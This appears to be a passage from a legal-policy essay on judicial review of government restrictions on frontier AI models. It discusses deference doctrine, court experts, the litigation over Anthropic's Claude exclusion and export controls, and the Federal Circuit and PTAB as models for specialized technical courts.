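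*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided 18 days earlier, required judges to give agency forecasts more deference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had instructed its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. No permanent repository existed, so the assumption could not be tested. The Court upheld it without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency is making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". The Court repeated this in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah.

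If the Commerce Department restricted a model, its reasons would probably include a measurement, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a forecast, such as the claim that somebody will use the model to cause a disaster. A judge can check the measurement against the file to see whether the department reported the score correctly, counted failed runs and responded to the developer's contrary results. On the forecast, the judge would defer to the department under *Baltimore Gas*. The department may therefore have an incentive to make claims that go further beyond its data, because those claims are safer in court.

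A developer would have several replies. O'Connor stressed that the no-leak assumption served a limited purpose, since the boards used it to estimate environmental effects and not to decide whether a reactor was safe. An order that takes a product off the market has a much larger purpose. She also noted that the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same table of estimates. And the deference depends on the agency having special expertise, which a new AI office might still be acquiring. Judges do sometimes reject a technical model outright. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's computer model of how a chemical spreads through the air because it bore no rational relationship to how that chemical was known to behave.

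In the 40-hour example, an agency that relied on the 71-hour estimate without mentioning the 11.3-hour one would probably lose under *State Farm*. An agency that set out all three figures, admitted that METR regarded none of them as robust, and chose the middle one to err on the side of safety would have a good chance of winning. The same model would need a permit in the second case but not, for now, in the first. Ordinary courts are fairly good at making an agency explain itself, but this kind of review gives much less assurance that the explanation is correct.

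### Whom a judge can ask for help

A judge reviewing an agency's file normally may not collect new evidence, so outside help is mostly limited to explaining what the file contains. A judge who decides the facts has wider powers, as could happen if a state attorney general sued a developer under one of the new state AI laws.

In such a trial, the judge must exclude expert testimony that rests on unreliable methods. The Supreme Court set this duty for federal judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and many states have adopted it. A judge may consider a method's known error rate, among other factors. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, reported interviews with 400 state trial judges, of whom only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. The survey is old, and the judges had no lawyers there to explain the concept, but a time horizon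 with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours would be hard for any judge to interpret.

Federal judges can also bring in people of their own choosing.

| Helper | What the person does | Can the parties challenge it? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert (Federal Rule of Evidence 706) | Studies a question, reports findings and may testify | Yes, by deposition and cross-examination | Evidence, which the judge or jury may reject |
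| Technical adviser (the court's inherent power) | Teaches the judge the subject, often in private | Usually not by cross-examination | None formally, though the judge may lean on it |
| Special master (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53) | Manages evidence or holds hearings, and recommends findings | Yes, by written objections | The judge decides objections to factual findings afresh, unless the parties agree otherwise |

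A technical adviser is the quickest option and the hardest for the parties to check. If an adviser misunderstands how METR fits its curves, the developer may never learn why it lost. Judges can reduce the problem by asking the adviser to write a report for both sides, though that slows the process.

Judges seldom appoint experts. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges on behalf of the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and training agency. About a fifth had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and roughly half of those had done so only once, though most judges thought such experts could be helpful. Judges said they saved appointments for unusual cases and did not want to take control of the dispute away from the parties. They also had trouble finding neutral experts in time and working out who would pay them. Their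 caution had some basis, because Cecil and Willging found that outcomes almost always agreed with the appointed expert's view. The rule lets a judge or jury reject that view, but in practice one appointment may decide the case.

Neutral experts would be particularly hard to find for cases about frontier AI, because many of the people who know how to evaluate the newest models have worked for a developer or depend on developers for access.

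Judges also read background material, mainly the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies. It explains subjects such as statistics and epidemiology to judges whose cases involve them. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, added chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science. More than 20 Republican state attorneys general objected to the climate chapter, arguing that it presented as settled some points disputed in current lawsuits. In February 2026, the Center removed the chapter from its version, but the National Academies kept the full text online.

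The removal suggests that guidance for judges on AI could meet similar opposition. A chapter explaining how developers train a language model is unlikely to upset anyone, but judges would need a chapter on how well benchmark scores predict real harm in the same cases where one side had a strong reason to attack it.

### The breast implant panel

The most ambitious use of Rule 706 came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women sued the manufacturers in the early 1990s, many claiming that leaking silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer, of the federal court in northern Alabama, oversaw the pretrial stage of the federal cases. In May 1996 he ordered the creation of a national science panel.

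Pointer first appointed a separate group to find candidates with no stake in the dispute. He then chose four scientists, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. He asked them whether existing research gave a reasonable scientific basis for saying that implants caused these diseases, and whether experts in their fields could legitimately disagree. The panel held hearings, listened to both sides' experts and read many studies. Each member drafted a chapter on their own field.

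The panel reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases. The lawyers then questioned its members on video, so that juries around the country could watch the testimony instead of calling the scientists to every trial. The plaintiffs attacked one member, Peter Tugwell, because of his dealings with a drug company that was a defendant, but Pointer kept him on. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, reached much the same conclusion as the panel, which is good evidence that Pointer's scientists were right.

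Much of the compensation had already been agreed by then. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and agreed to a $3.2 billion settlement in 1998, before the national panel reported. Judge Robert Jones in Oregon worked much faster than the panel. In 1996 he appointed four technical advisers, held hearings with the parties' experts, and excluded the plaintiffs' causation evidence within a few months, although he delayed the effect of his ruling until the panel reported.

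A panel on AI capability would have less evidence than Pointer's scientists, who had years of published studies on a product that stayed the same. Evaluators of a new model usually have a few weeks of test runs, many of them confidential. Pointer's panel also took about two and a half years from his order to its report. If frontier models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for that long, they would grow more than 300-fold. Jones's method is therefore more realistic to copy, at least for deciding whether an agency's test was sound.

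### The June order on Claude Fable 5

Courts have given little scrutiny to the US government's most direct restriction of an AI model over its capabilities. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mondaq (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The department was responding to reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

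The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. On June 26 the department let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic chose to work with the government and did not sue.

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington after its Canadian developers, who worked from Canada, lost access to Fable 5. Business Standard reports that the defendants included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", saying competitors would gain ground that it could not recover. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was worried about the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing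 the same to OpenAI.

Legion was poorly placed to test the government's technical claim. As a customer, it knew how losing Fable 5 had affected it, but not how Commerce had tested the safeguards or what Anthropic had said in reply. It also faced the export control exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. The government lifted the controls after only 18 days, so it could then argue that the case was over.

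Anthropic had the evidence and did not sue. It may have judged that cooperating would bring its models back faster than a court could, and their return after 18 days suggests it was right. A company that also sells to the government, or expects to need its approval for the next model, has further reasons not to sue. Developers could therefore appeal fewer capability findings than they dispute, whether a court or a tribunal hears the appeals.

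### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Anthropic went to court over another decision, and the case is the fullest example so far of ordinary judges reviewing a security finding about an AI model. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, 2026, and on March 3 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally excluded Claude from the department's supply chain.

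He relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls rarely used. The act lets an agency exclude an information technology supplier to reduce the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, without a trial. The court must set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record.

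Hegseth was concerned that Claude's maker could cause it to refuse military tasks. He did not claim that the model was too powerful, and the case involved no capability threshold. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage on free speech that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. But the case did include the technical question of how much control a developer keeps over a model after handing it to a customer.

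In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the security finding. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks, and a disagreement about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. He concluded that the department reasonably worried that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

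The majority did not question the government closely about the technology. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. It also counted past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed.

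A judge in Leventhal's tradition would have wanted to know who decides when an update is installed, a detail that a technical adviser could have explained in an afternoon. If the Pentagon can test a new version and decline it, the supplier has much less power over a working weapons system than if updates are installed automatically.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read the statute to treat training restrictions into Claude as manipulating it, whether or not Anthropic had a bad motive. Because training alone was enough, the court had less need to decide whether the company could also alter a running system.

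Procedure had little effect on the outcome either. The act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets an agency delay both for an urgent security reason. Anthropic (2026) stated in its opening brief that it did not receive the March 3 determination until March 19. The majority held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. According to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because more process "would not have affected" the outcome. Bazelon would have objected, since he valued procedure because judges cannot know what a better argument would have revealed.

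Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her dissent did not depend on a different view of how Claude works.

The judges had shown caution before the ruling. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's emergency request to pause the exclusion while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports the court's concern about "judicial management" of the military's use of AI. At the argument in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block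 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges also received sixteen outside briefs, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and fifteen of the sixteen supported Anthropic.

A generalist judge in California reached the opposite result on a closely related Pentagon order, which designated Anthropic under a narrower statute covering sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On August 27, Judge Rita Lin held that this definition did not fit a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different statutes, but Lin's order shows that a judge without technical training can notice when the government has little evidence.

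Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that the ruling excused the missing notice, conflicted with the court's precedents on due process, and overlooked evidence of retaliation. The company warned that American firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

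The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. The petition contains no argument for closer judicial review of the technology, so even a win for Anthropic might do little to clarify how courts should test the government's claims about a model.

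### Diane Wood's case for generalists

Diane Wood, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, has defended generalist judges since a lecture in 1997. She accepts that specialists can be quicker and better informed, but thinks the drawbacks of specialization outweigh these advantages. She argues that generalists "cannot hide behind specialized vocabulary", so they have to write rulings that outsiders can follow. They are hard for an industry to capture because they stand outside its culture. They also see how different areas of law connect, and a varied caseload helps attract able people to the job.

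Wood's best argument for AI cases is that in a contested field, a specialist judge either arrives with the views of one camp or acquires them, while a generalist is more likely to leave policy to Congress and the executive. AI safety is such a field, because many people who know enough to judge dangerous capabilities have also taken a position on how fast companies should build AI. The Anthropic cases also support her view. Most of what the judges had to decide concerned free speech, due process, procurement and the meaning of "manipulate", and an expert in machine learning would have had no special skill in these subjects.

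Generalist judges may belong to no camp within a technical field and still bring political leanings to a case. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied appeals court rulings on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions, and Republican appointees were more likely to uphold conservative ones. The deferential standard leaves room for this because a judge can usually describe an agency's weak explanation as either adequate or inadequate.

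The more serious objection is that a generalist judge's independence may not help a developer much if the judge defers to the agency. If the officials who test models favor the companies or the military's wishes, a judge who cannot tell a sound test from a bad one will usually approve the result, and so pass on the officials' bias without sharing it. Wood would answer that opposing parties expose bad tests, and well-funded developers can hire good experts. That answer is weaker for a small customer like Legion, or for members of the public who think the agency has let a dangerous model through.

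Wood herself narrowed the claim in 2015, arguing that the case for specialization is weaker the higher a court stands and stronger at the first hearing, especially if the statute is complex and expert testimony is critical. An appeal over a model's capability would involve both a complex statute and critical expert testimony. She also welcomed an experiment in which some trial judges volunteered for extra patent cases while keeping a mixed docket. Her defense of generalist appeals courts is strongest when someone competent and independent has already found the facts. Under the FRONTIER Act as published in July, the Secretary who issued the order would hold the first hearing, and the generalist court would be the first independent body to examine the evidence.

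## What has the Federal Circuit shown about sending one technical field to one court?

Diane Wood's doubts about specialized judging extend to the Federal Circuit, the largest American example. In a 2013 lecture she questioned whether it should keep its exclusive jurisdiction over patent appeals. Her main objection, according to Bock's *The Federal Circuit’s Experimental Prism* (2023), is that exclusive jurisdiction prevents other courts from trying different answers to the same legal question, a process lawyers call percolation. The Federal Circuit has now heard patent appeals for more than forty years, and scholars have probably measured its work more closely than that of any American court except the Supreme Court. Anyone who wants to send AI disputes to a single court therefore has a good deal of evidence to check first.

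### Why Congress created the court

Before 1982, the loser of a patent trial appealed to the regional court of appeals. These courts applied the same statute but reached very different results. Kumar (2019), in *Patent Court Specialization*, cites a count from 1974 in which the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, had upheld 70% of the patents before it and the Eighth Circuit, based in St. Louis, only 11%. Patent owners responded by suing wherever the law favored them, which is known as forum shopping.

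When Congress set up the Federal Circuit, opponents warned that a patent court would develop tunnel vision or fall under the influence of interest groups. Congress responded by giving the court several other subjects, including government contracts and federal employees' job disputes. According to the Senate report, this variety would prevent any special interest from dominating the court.

Patents grew to fill most of the court's docket. Judge Pauline Newman, who joined the court in 1984, recalled that patents made up about 12% of the early docket. By 2016 the share was 63%, according to figures Kumar takes from Judge Timothy Dyk, who put patents at about 80% of the court's work. The main cause of the growth was a 2011 law that let outsiders challenge patents before a new tribunal inside the patent office, because the tribunal's decisions can also be appealed to the Federal Circuit. The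 share has since fallen. The Federal Circuit's *Table B-8* lists 1,270 appeals filed in the year to September 2025, of which 349 came from the patent office, 309 from district courts and 18 from the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents. Together these make up 53% of the docket, including some trademark cases.

A patent owner can still sue in district courts around the country, before a generalist judge and often a jury, but almost every appeal then goes to the Federal Circuit. In its first decision, the Federal Circuit adopted the precedents of the two older specialized courts it had replaced, so it began with decades of case law. The regional courts' patent rulings were no longer binding.

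Congress authorized 12 judgeships for the Federal Circuit. In mid-2025, 11 judges were hearing cases, and five of them had degrees in engineering or chemistry. The other six had only legal training for a mostly technical docket, as most federal judges would for an AI case.

### How patents fared after 1982

The new court quickly made patents harder to defeat. Between 1982 and 1985 it began requiring "clear and convincing" evidence before a judge or jury could find a patent invalid. It also gave more weight to facts such as an invention's commercial success when deciding whether the invention had been too obvious to patent.

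*The Federal Circuit Enriched Patent Owners Without Eliciting Better Inventions* (Hou, Png and Xiong, 2023) compared 1,299 patent decisions from before the change with 1,260 from after it, excluding the transitional years.

| Court's decision | 1968–1982 | 1986–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent invalid | 58% | 24% |
| Patent valid but not infringed | 11% | 34% |
| Patent valid and infringed | 31% | 42% |

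These raw figures could mislead, because a change in the law also changes which disputes people take to court. Hou and colleagues therefore built an index of how far the law had moved in each region. They used a statistical model to predict each ruling from the region, the year, the type of technology, the number of claims in the patent and several features of the lawsuit. The index measures the change in rulings that those other factors do not explain. The law moved furthest toward patent owners in the First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts. In the Tenth Circuit, where owners were already doing well, it moved slightly against them.

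The article then examines whether society got better inventions in return. It measures the commercial value of listed companies' patents by the rise in the owner's share price around the grant, and their technical quality mainly by how often other companies' later patents cited them. With the average shift in the law, a patent's value rose by an estimated 11.7% and its citations fell by 3.6%. The 95% confidence interval for value runs from −2.8% to 48.4%, so the average patent may have gained nothing, and the fall in citations could also be due to chance. The gain in value is clearer in industries where patents had previously given weak protection. The article's title claims more than these estimates support, but the article gives strong evidence that one court greatly changed the results of patent cases within a few years.

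The Federal Circuit did not make patent law fully uniform. Hou and colleagues found that outcomes in different regions moved closer together but still differed after 1985, although the statistical evidence for the remaining gap is borderline. Different judges still held the trials, and patent owners kept choosing among them. Kumar reports that in 2015 they filed about 43% of all US patent cases in the Eastern District of Texas, where a single judge received a quarter of the national total. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because it names a single district court for challenges to emergency orders.

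The court's tilt toward patent owners did not last either. By 2004, Rochelle Dreyfuss, a law professor who had studied the court since its early years, thought suspicions of bias had largely faded (*The Federal Circuit*). Bagatell found that patent owners did poorly overall in 2025, and that the court ruled only once that year that contested claims covered a type of invention eligible for a patent (*Fed Circ Patent Decisions 2025*). The Supreme Court's decisions explain much of why such rulings were so rare.

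### Do trained judges decide differently?

Miller and Curry, in *Experts Judging Experts* (2013), tested whether judges with technical training defer less to an agency. They collected 67 cases from 1997 to 2007 in which the patent office's internal appeals board had refused a patent because the invention was obvious. The Federal Circuit's judges cast 200 votes in these cases, 28% of them to reverse the board. Five judges met the study's definition of an expert, which required a technical degree and experience as a patent lawyer before joining the court.

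A politically moderate expert was 29 percentage points more likely to vote for reversal than a moderate judge without the training. Having at least one expert on a panel made all its members 39 points more likely to reverse. Miller and Curry suggest that generalist judges elsewhere may defer to agencies too much, because people who know enough to check an agency's work find more fault with it. If the same holds for AI, a court with one or two trained evaluators would overturn more capability determinations than the D.C. Circuit would.

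It is not clear that they would be right to do so. In every case in the sample, the office had refused a patent, so a vote against the agency was also a vote for an inventor. Judges who had been patent lawyers may have spotted errors that other judges missed, or they may simply have liked patents. Miller and Curry expected their result partly for the second reason, because earlier research had found that patent lawyers supported such judges in the belief that they would favor patents. Telling these explanations apart would also require cases in which the office had granted a patent and an opponent appealed. An AI court would raise the same question if judges who had worked at AI laboratories kept ruling for developers. Miller and Curry also warn that patent law may differ from other fields.

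Their finding on experience bears more directly on a new court. They counted the years each judge had served, from none to 23, and found that long service made no measurable difference to how often judges voted against the board. *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts* (2009), their earlier article on the same kind of case, found that prior training made judges' votes follow their political views more closely, while time on the court did not. On this evidence, prior training affected judges' votes much more than time on the court did, which weakens the usual argument for a narrow docket, that judges learn from repetition. The evidence is limited, since years on the court are a crude measure of learning and a judge may reason better without reversing more often.

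Judges' training may also affect who writes the law. Wasserman and Slack's *Can There Be Too Much Specialization* (2021) examined who wrote the Federal Circuit's opinions between 2004 and 2018, and found that judges regularly specialized in particular subjects. They think this can help a generalist court but is riskier on a specialized one, where the law may come to reflect the preferences of a few judges, and they link the practice to several heavily criticized rulings. The risk would be greater on a three-judge AI court with one machine-learning specialist, because the other two would probably ask that colleague to write most of the technical opinions, and few people outside the court would rule on the same questions.

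### Disagreement inside a single court

When several appeals courts hear the same kind of case, the Supreme Court can tell from their conflicting rulings that a legal question is unsettled. No other appeals court shares the Federal Circuit's role in patent law, so the main sign of an unsettled question is dissent among its own judges.

For years Judge Newman wrote many of the Federal Circuit's dissents. She generally favored strong patent rights and often disagreed with Judge Dyk, who more frequently sided with companies accused of infringement. Law professor Dennis Crouch studied almost 5,000 of the court's precedential opinions and found that about 19% of those issued between 2005 and 2022 drew a dissent (*Federal Circuit Dissent Rates Collapse After Newman's Removal*, 2026). Newman's colleagues suspended her in 2023, citing concerns about her health and her ability to manage her work,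 which she disputes. The dissent rate fell to 6% in 2024 and was lower still in 2025.

Judge Newman's absence alone does not account for the fall in dissents. Panels without her used to produce dissents in more than 12% of cases, about twice the recent rate. Crouch considers several explanations, including that her example had encouraged other judges to dissent, that newer judges agree on more, and that some disputed questions are now settled. If the law has settled, the drop is a good sign. But the Supreme Court had taken nine cases in which Newman dissented and agreed with her in eight, so her dissents were often good warnings. A smaller court could depend even more on one member who is willing to dissent.

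*Expertise, Ideology, and Dissent* (Gugliuzza, Nash and Rantanen, 2025) analyzed the Federal Circuit's dissents and other separate opinions from 2008 to 2021. Judges' professional backgrounds and ideology both had some effect, but the party of the appointing president explained much less of the disagreement than it does on the Supreme Court or the regional appeals courts. Democratic presidents had appointed eight of the eleven judges sitting in June 2025, by Crouch's count, but that is little help in predicting how they would rule on a patent. Senators choosing judges for an AI court could learn more by asking how dangerous a candidate thinks current models are than by looking at party.

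### What the Supreme Court's interventions show

Critics of the Federal Circuit usually cite four Supreme Court decisions. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that courts should almost always order an infringer to stop, and told judges to apply the same test for injunctions that they use in other areas of law. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), it held that the Federal Circuit had applied its test for obvious inventions too rigidly. *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) struck down patents on a way of adjusting drug doses because they essentially claimed a law of nature. *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) ruled out patents on abstract ideas carried out by an ordinary computer.

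The Supreme Court affirmed the Federal Circuit's judgment in *Alice*, so the case doesn't count as a reversal. It is better evidence of disorder within the specialized court, whose ten participating judges had written seven opinions without a majority agreeing on the reasoning. A run of reversals is also not surprising by itself, because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and reverses most of those it takes, whichever court they come from.

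The content of the reversals is more informative. In *eBay* and *KSR*, the justices objected to special patent rules that were stricter than the general law or the statute required. This supports the fear of tunnel vision, because judges who rarely hear other kinds of case are less often reminded that their rules are unusual. *Mayo* and *Alice* mostly reflect a disagreement about policy. Newman and others argued that the Supreme Court's approach left valuable medical discoveries without protection, and members of Congress have proposed changing it. The Supreme Court had the last word in both cases, but that doesn't show which court understood the technology or the economics better.

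The Supreme Court was also slow to correct the Federal Circuit. According to Dreyfuss, it reviewed only two of the Federal Circuit's patent cases in that court's first five years, both on procedural points. It decided *KSR* 25 years after Congress created the Federal Circuit. Patents last about 20 years, so even a late correction helps many owners and competitors, but a correction that took even a few years would do little for an AI developer whose model was obsolete by then.

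### Four verdicts on the experiment

Dreyfuss gave a qualified defense of the Federal Circuit in 2004. She reported that practicing lawyers generally considered a single appeals court a great improvement, that forum shopping among appeals courts had largely ended, and that other countries were copying the model. But she also reported complaints that the judges paid little attention to academic research and issued too few opinions that others could rely on. In one study from the 1990s, Federal Circuit judges signed an average of 11.55 opinions a year, against 26.28 for appeals judges generally. The researchers had not designed the comparison to assess the Federal Circuit, whose patent cases are unusually complex.

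Paul Gugliuzza, who wrote the 2025 study with two co-authors, was much harsher in a post written shortly before the court's fortieth anniversary. He concluded that the experiment had failed and that Congress should consider abolishing the court. He thought it had been captured by patent lawyers rather than by patent owners or accused infringers, between whom its rulings were fairly balanced. In his account, the court encouraged companies to obtain patents and sue over them while leaving the outcome uncertain enough that both sides kept paying lawyers. He wanted a patent court to make litigation cheaper and faster without making it less accurate, and he thought the Federal Circuit had not done that.

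His evidence for the balance is better than his evidence for the motive. Patent lawsuits could have multiplied because the software and electronics industries grew, and it is hard to measure how much the judges enjoy conferences and public attention. The balance may depend on who comes before the court. A large company can own the patent in one case and be accused of infringement in the next, so it has some reason to want moderate rules. In an appeal over an AI restriction, the government would always be on one side and usually a developer on the other, and neither would expect to change sides.

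Kumar criticizes how the Federal Circuit has treated the patent office. For years the court reviewed the office almost as if the office were a lower court, with less deference than the Administrative Procedure Act requires. The Supreme Court corrected this in *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), but Kumar argues that the judges found ways around the ruling, for example by treating disputes that were partly factual as purely legal. Miller and Curry found no statistically significant change in the judges' votes after *Zurko*. Kumar also describes judges who lobbied Congress against changes to patent law and criticized the office in public. She wants Congress to give the office more power to make rules, so that it can serve as a counterweight to the court.

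Since *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to draft such a grant of power carefully. For AI, some of what Kumar criticizes could be useful. A developer whose first hearing is before the Secretary who restricted its model may reasonably want judges willing to question the Secretary's test. But judges who believe they know the field may go further and replace the agency's tolerance for risk with their own.

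Bock doubts that specialization caused most of the court's problems. The Federal Circuit uses the same three-judge panels, rules of precedent and methods of assigning opinions as the other appeals courts. He argues that the faults may be common to all of these courts but easier to see in one that receives so many similar cases. The records cannot fully settle the point, because they don't show how the regional courts would have handled patent appeals since 1982. His argument also implies that faults scholars found in this court within a few years would take much longer to find in a court with few cases.

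### Five cases a year

The new court had plenty of patent work from the start. It has received at least 959 appeals every year since 1983, according to the Federal Circuit's *Historical Caseload*. In the year to September 2025, its judges decided 613 appeals from the patent office, district courts and the trade commission. Three judges sit on each panel, so eleven judges sharing the work evenly would each have voted in about 167. The true figure is lower because senior judges take some of the cases.

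If an AI court had three judges who heard five appeals a year together, each judge would need 33 years to cast as many votes as a Federal Circuit judge could cast in one year on patents and related matters. The judges' knowledge might also go out of date between cases. A patent judge who learns to interpret a patent's claims can use that skill on a drug one month and a phone the next. A judge who had mastered METR's method in February 2026 would have had to relearn part of it after the March correction.

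The cases would also be hard because the first judges to interpret "imminent catastrophic risk" would have no earlier rulings to compare them with, whereas a patent judge often has hundreds. Five rulings a year might settle some broad questions, such as whether a successful cheating attempt counts toward a model's score, but would leave most combinations of model, test and safeguard undecided.

Uniformity depends less on the number of cases. Patent law lacked uniformity because a dozen appeals courts were ruling on the same questions. The FRONTIER Act provides a single route of appeal, so the law could become uniform without a specialized court. But one district judge's ruling does not bind another, and the D.C. Circuit might rarely get to rule in time. Congress could reduce that problem by assigning all such cases to the same two or three district judges, who would also keep hearing their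 ordinary cases.

A small docket would also make bias harder to detect. Hou and colleagues could compare thousands of patent decisions with decisions from before 1982. Suppose a fair AI court would uphold 60% of the government's orders and a biased one would uphold 80%. A standard statistical test would need about 40 rulings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which would take eight years at five rulings a year. Researchers also wouldn't know that 60% was the fair rate, because there would be no earlier courts to compare it with.

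Speed is the one clear advantage of having few cases. According to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*, the median patent appeal from a district court or the patent office took more than 20 months in 2025. If the time horizons of frontier AI models kept doubling at their recent pace, they would grow about 47-fold in that time. Judges with five cases a year could start on each one immediately if they did not have to wait for the evidence.

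The docket might grow, since a permit law like the 40-hour example could produce dozens of determinations a year if many developers had models near the threshold. Congress could also keep the judges busy by adding related subjects, such as export controls and cybersecurity orders, which would make the court more like a generalist one and broaden its judges' view. Congress also gave the Federal Circuit subjects besides patents in 1982, but patents still came to take up most of its time.

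## What has the Patent Trial and Appeal Board shown about technically trained judges inside an agency?

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which Congress created in the America Invents Act of 2011, is the closest American model for an expert tribunal on AI. The board is part of the patent office, which belongs to the Commerce Department, the department that would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

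### How the board works

A patent's claims define what only the owner may make, use or sell. In an inter partes review, the board's main procedure, anyone except the owner can ask the board to cancel claims by arguing that earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious. Most challengers are companies defending themselves in court. More than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the challenger also attacks the patent, according to a patent office figure in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). C4IP, the Council for Innovation Promotion, campaigns for strong patent rights.

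According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, the board has hundreds of judges, who need scientific ability as well as legal knowledge and sit in panels of three. The Secretary of Commerce appoints them after consulting the patent office's director.

The board hears a challenge only if the director first finds a "reasonable likelihood" that the challenger would win on at least one claim, according to Baker Botts' *Estoppel Considerations In Post-Grant Proceedings* (2026). Patent lawyers call this step institution. From 2012 until 2025, directors left the decision to the board's panels.

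After admission, the two sides exchange evidence, question each other's experts and argue before the panel. The panel must issue its final decision within a year of admission, with up to six more months for good cause, according to The Federal Lawyer's *A Blast to the Past* (2026). Admission takes about six months, so a normal case lasts around 18 months. The challenger only has to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, whereas a court requires clear and convincing evidence.

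### Judges, juries and the board on appeal

Patent law allows a rare comparison between experts and other decision-makers, because the board, district judges and juries all decide whether patents are valid and the Federal Circuit reviews their decisions. Sipe (2018), in *Experts, Generalists, Laypeople -- and the Federal Circuit*, hand-coded more than 2,000 of that court's orders and opinions, recording each validity finding and how the court ruled on it.

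The court affirmed the board's findings more often than district judges' findings, especially on questions of fact, but it affirmed juries most often. A district judge's experience with patent cases made no apparent difference, and neither did the type of technology. This ranking fits the rules of deference much better than it fits differences in skill, since jurors need no training in law or science.

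| Who made the finding | Required training | When the Federal Circuit overturns a finding of fact | Affirmance in Sipe's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | None | No reasonable jury could have made it | Highest |
| Patent Trial and Appeal Board | Law and science | No reasonable person could have made it on the record | Middle |
| District judge | Law | It is clearly wrong | Lowest |

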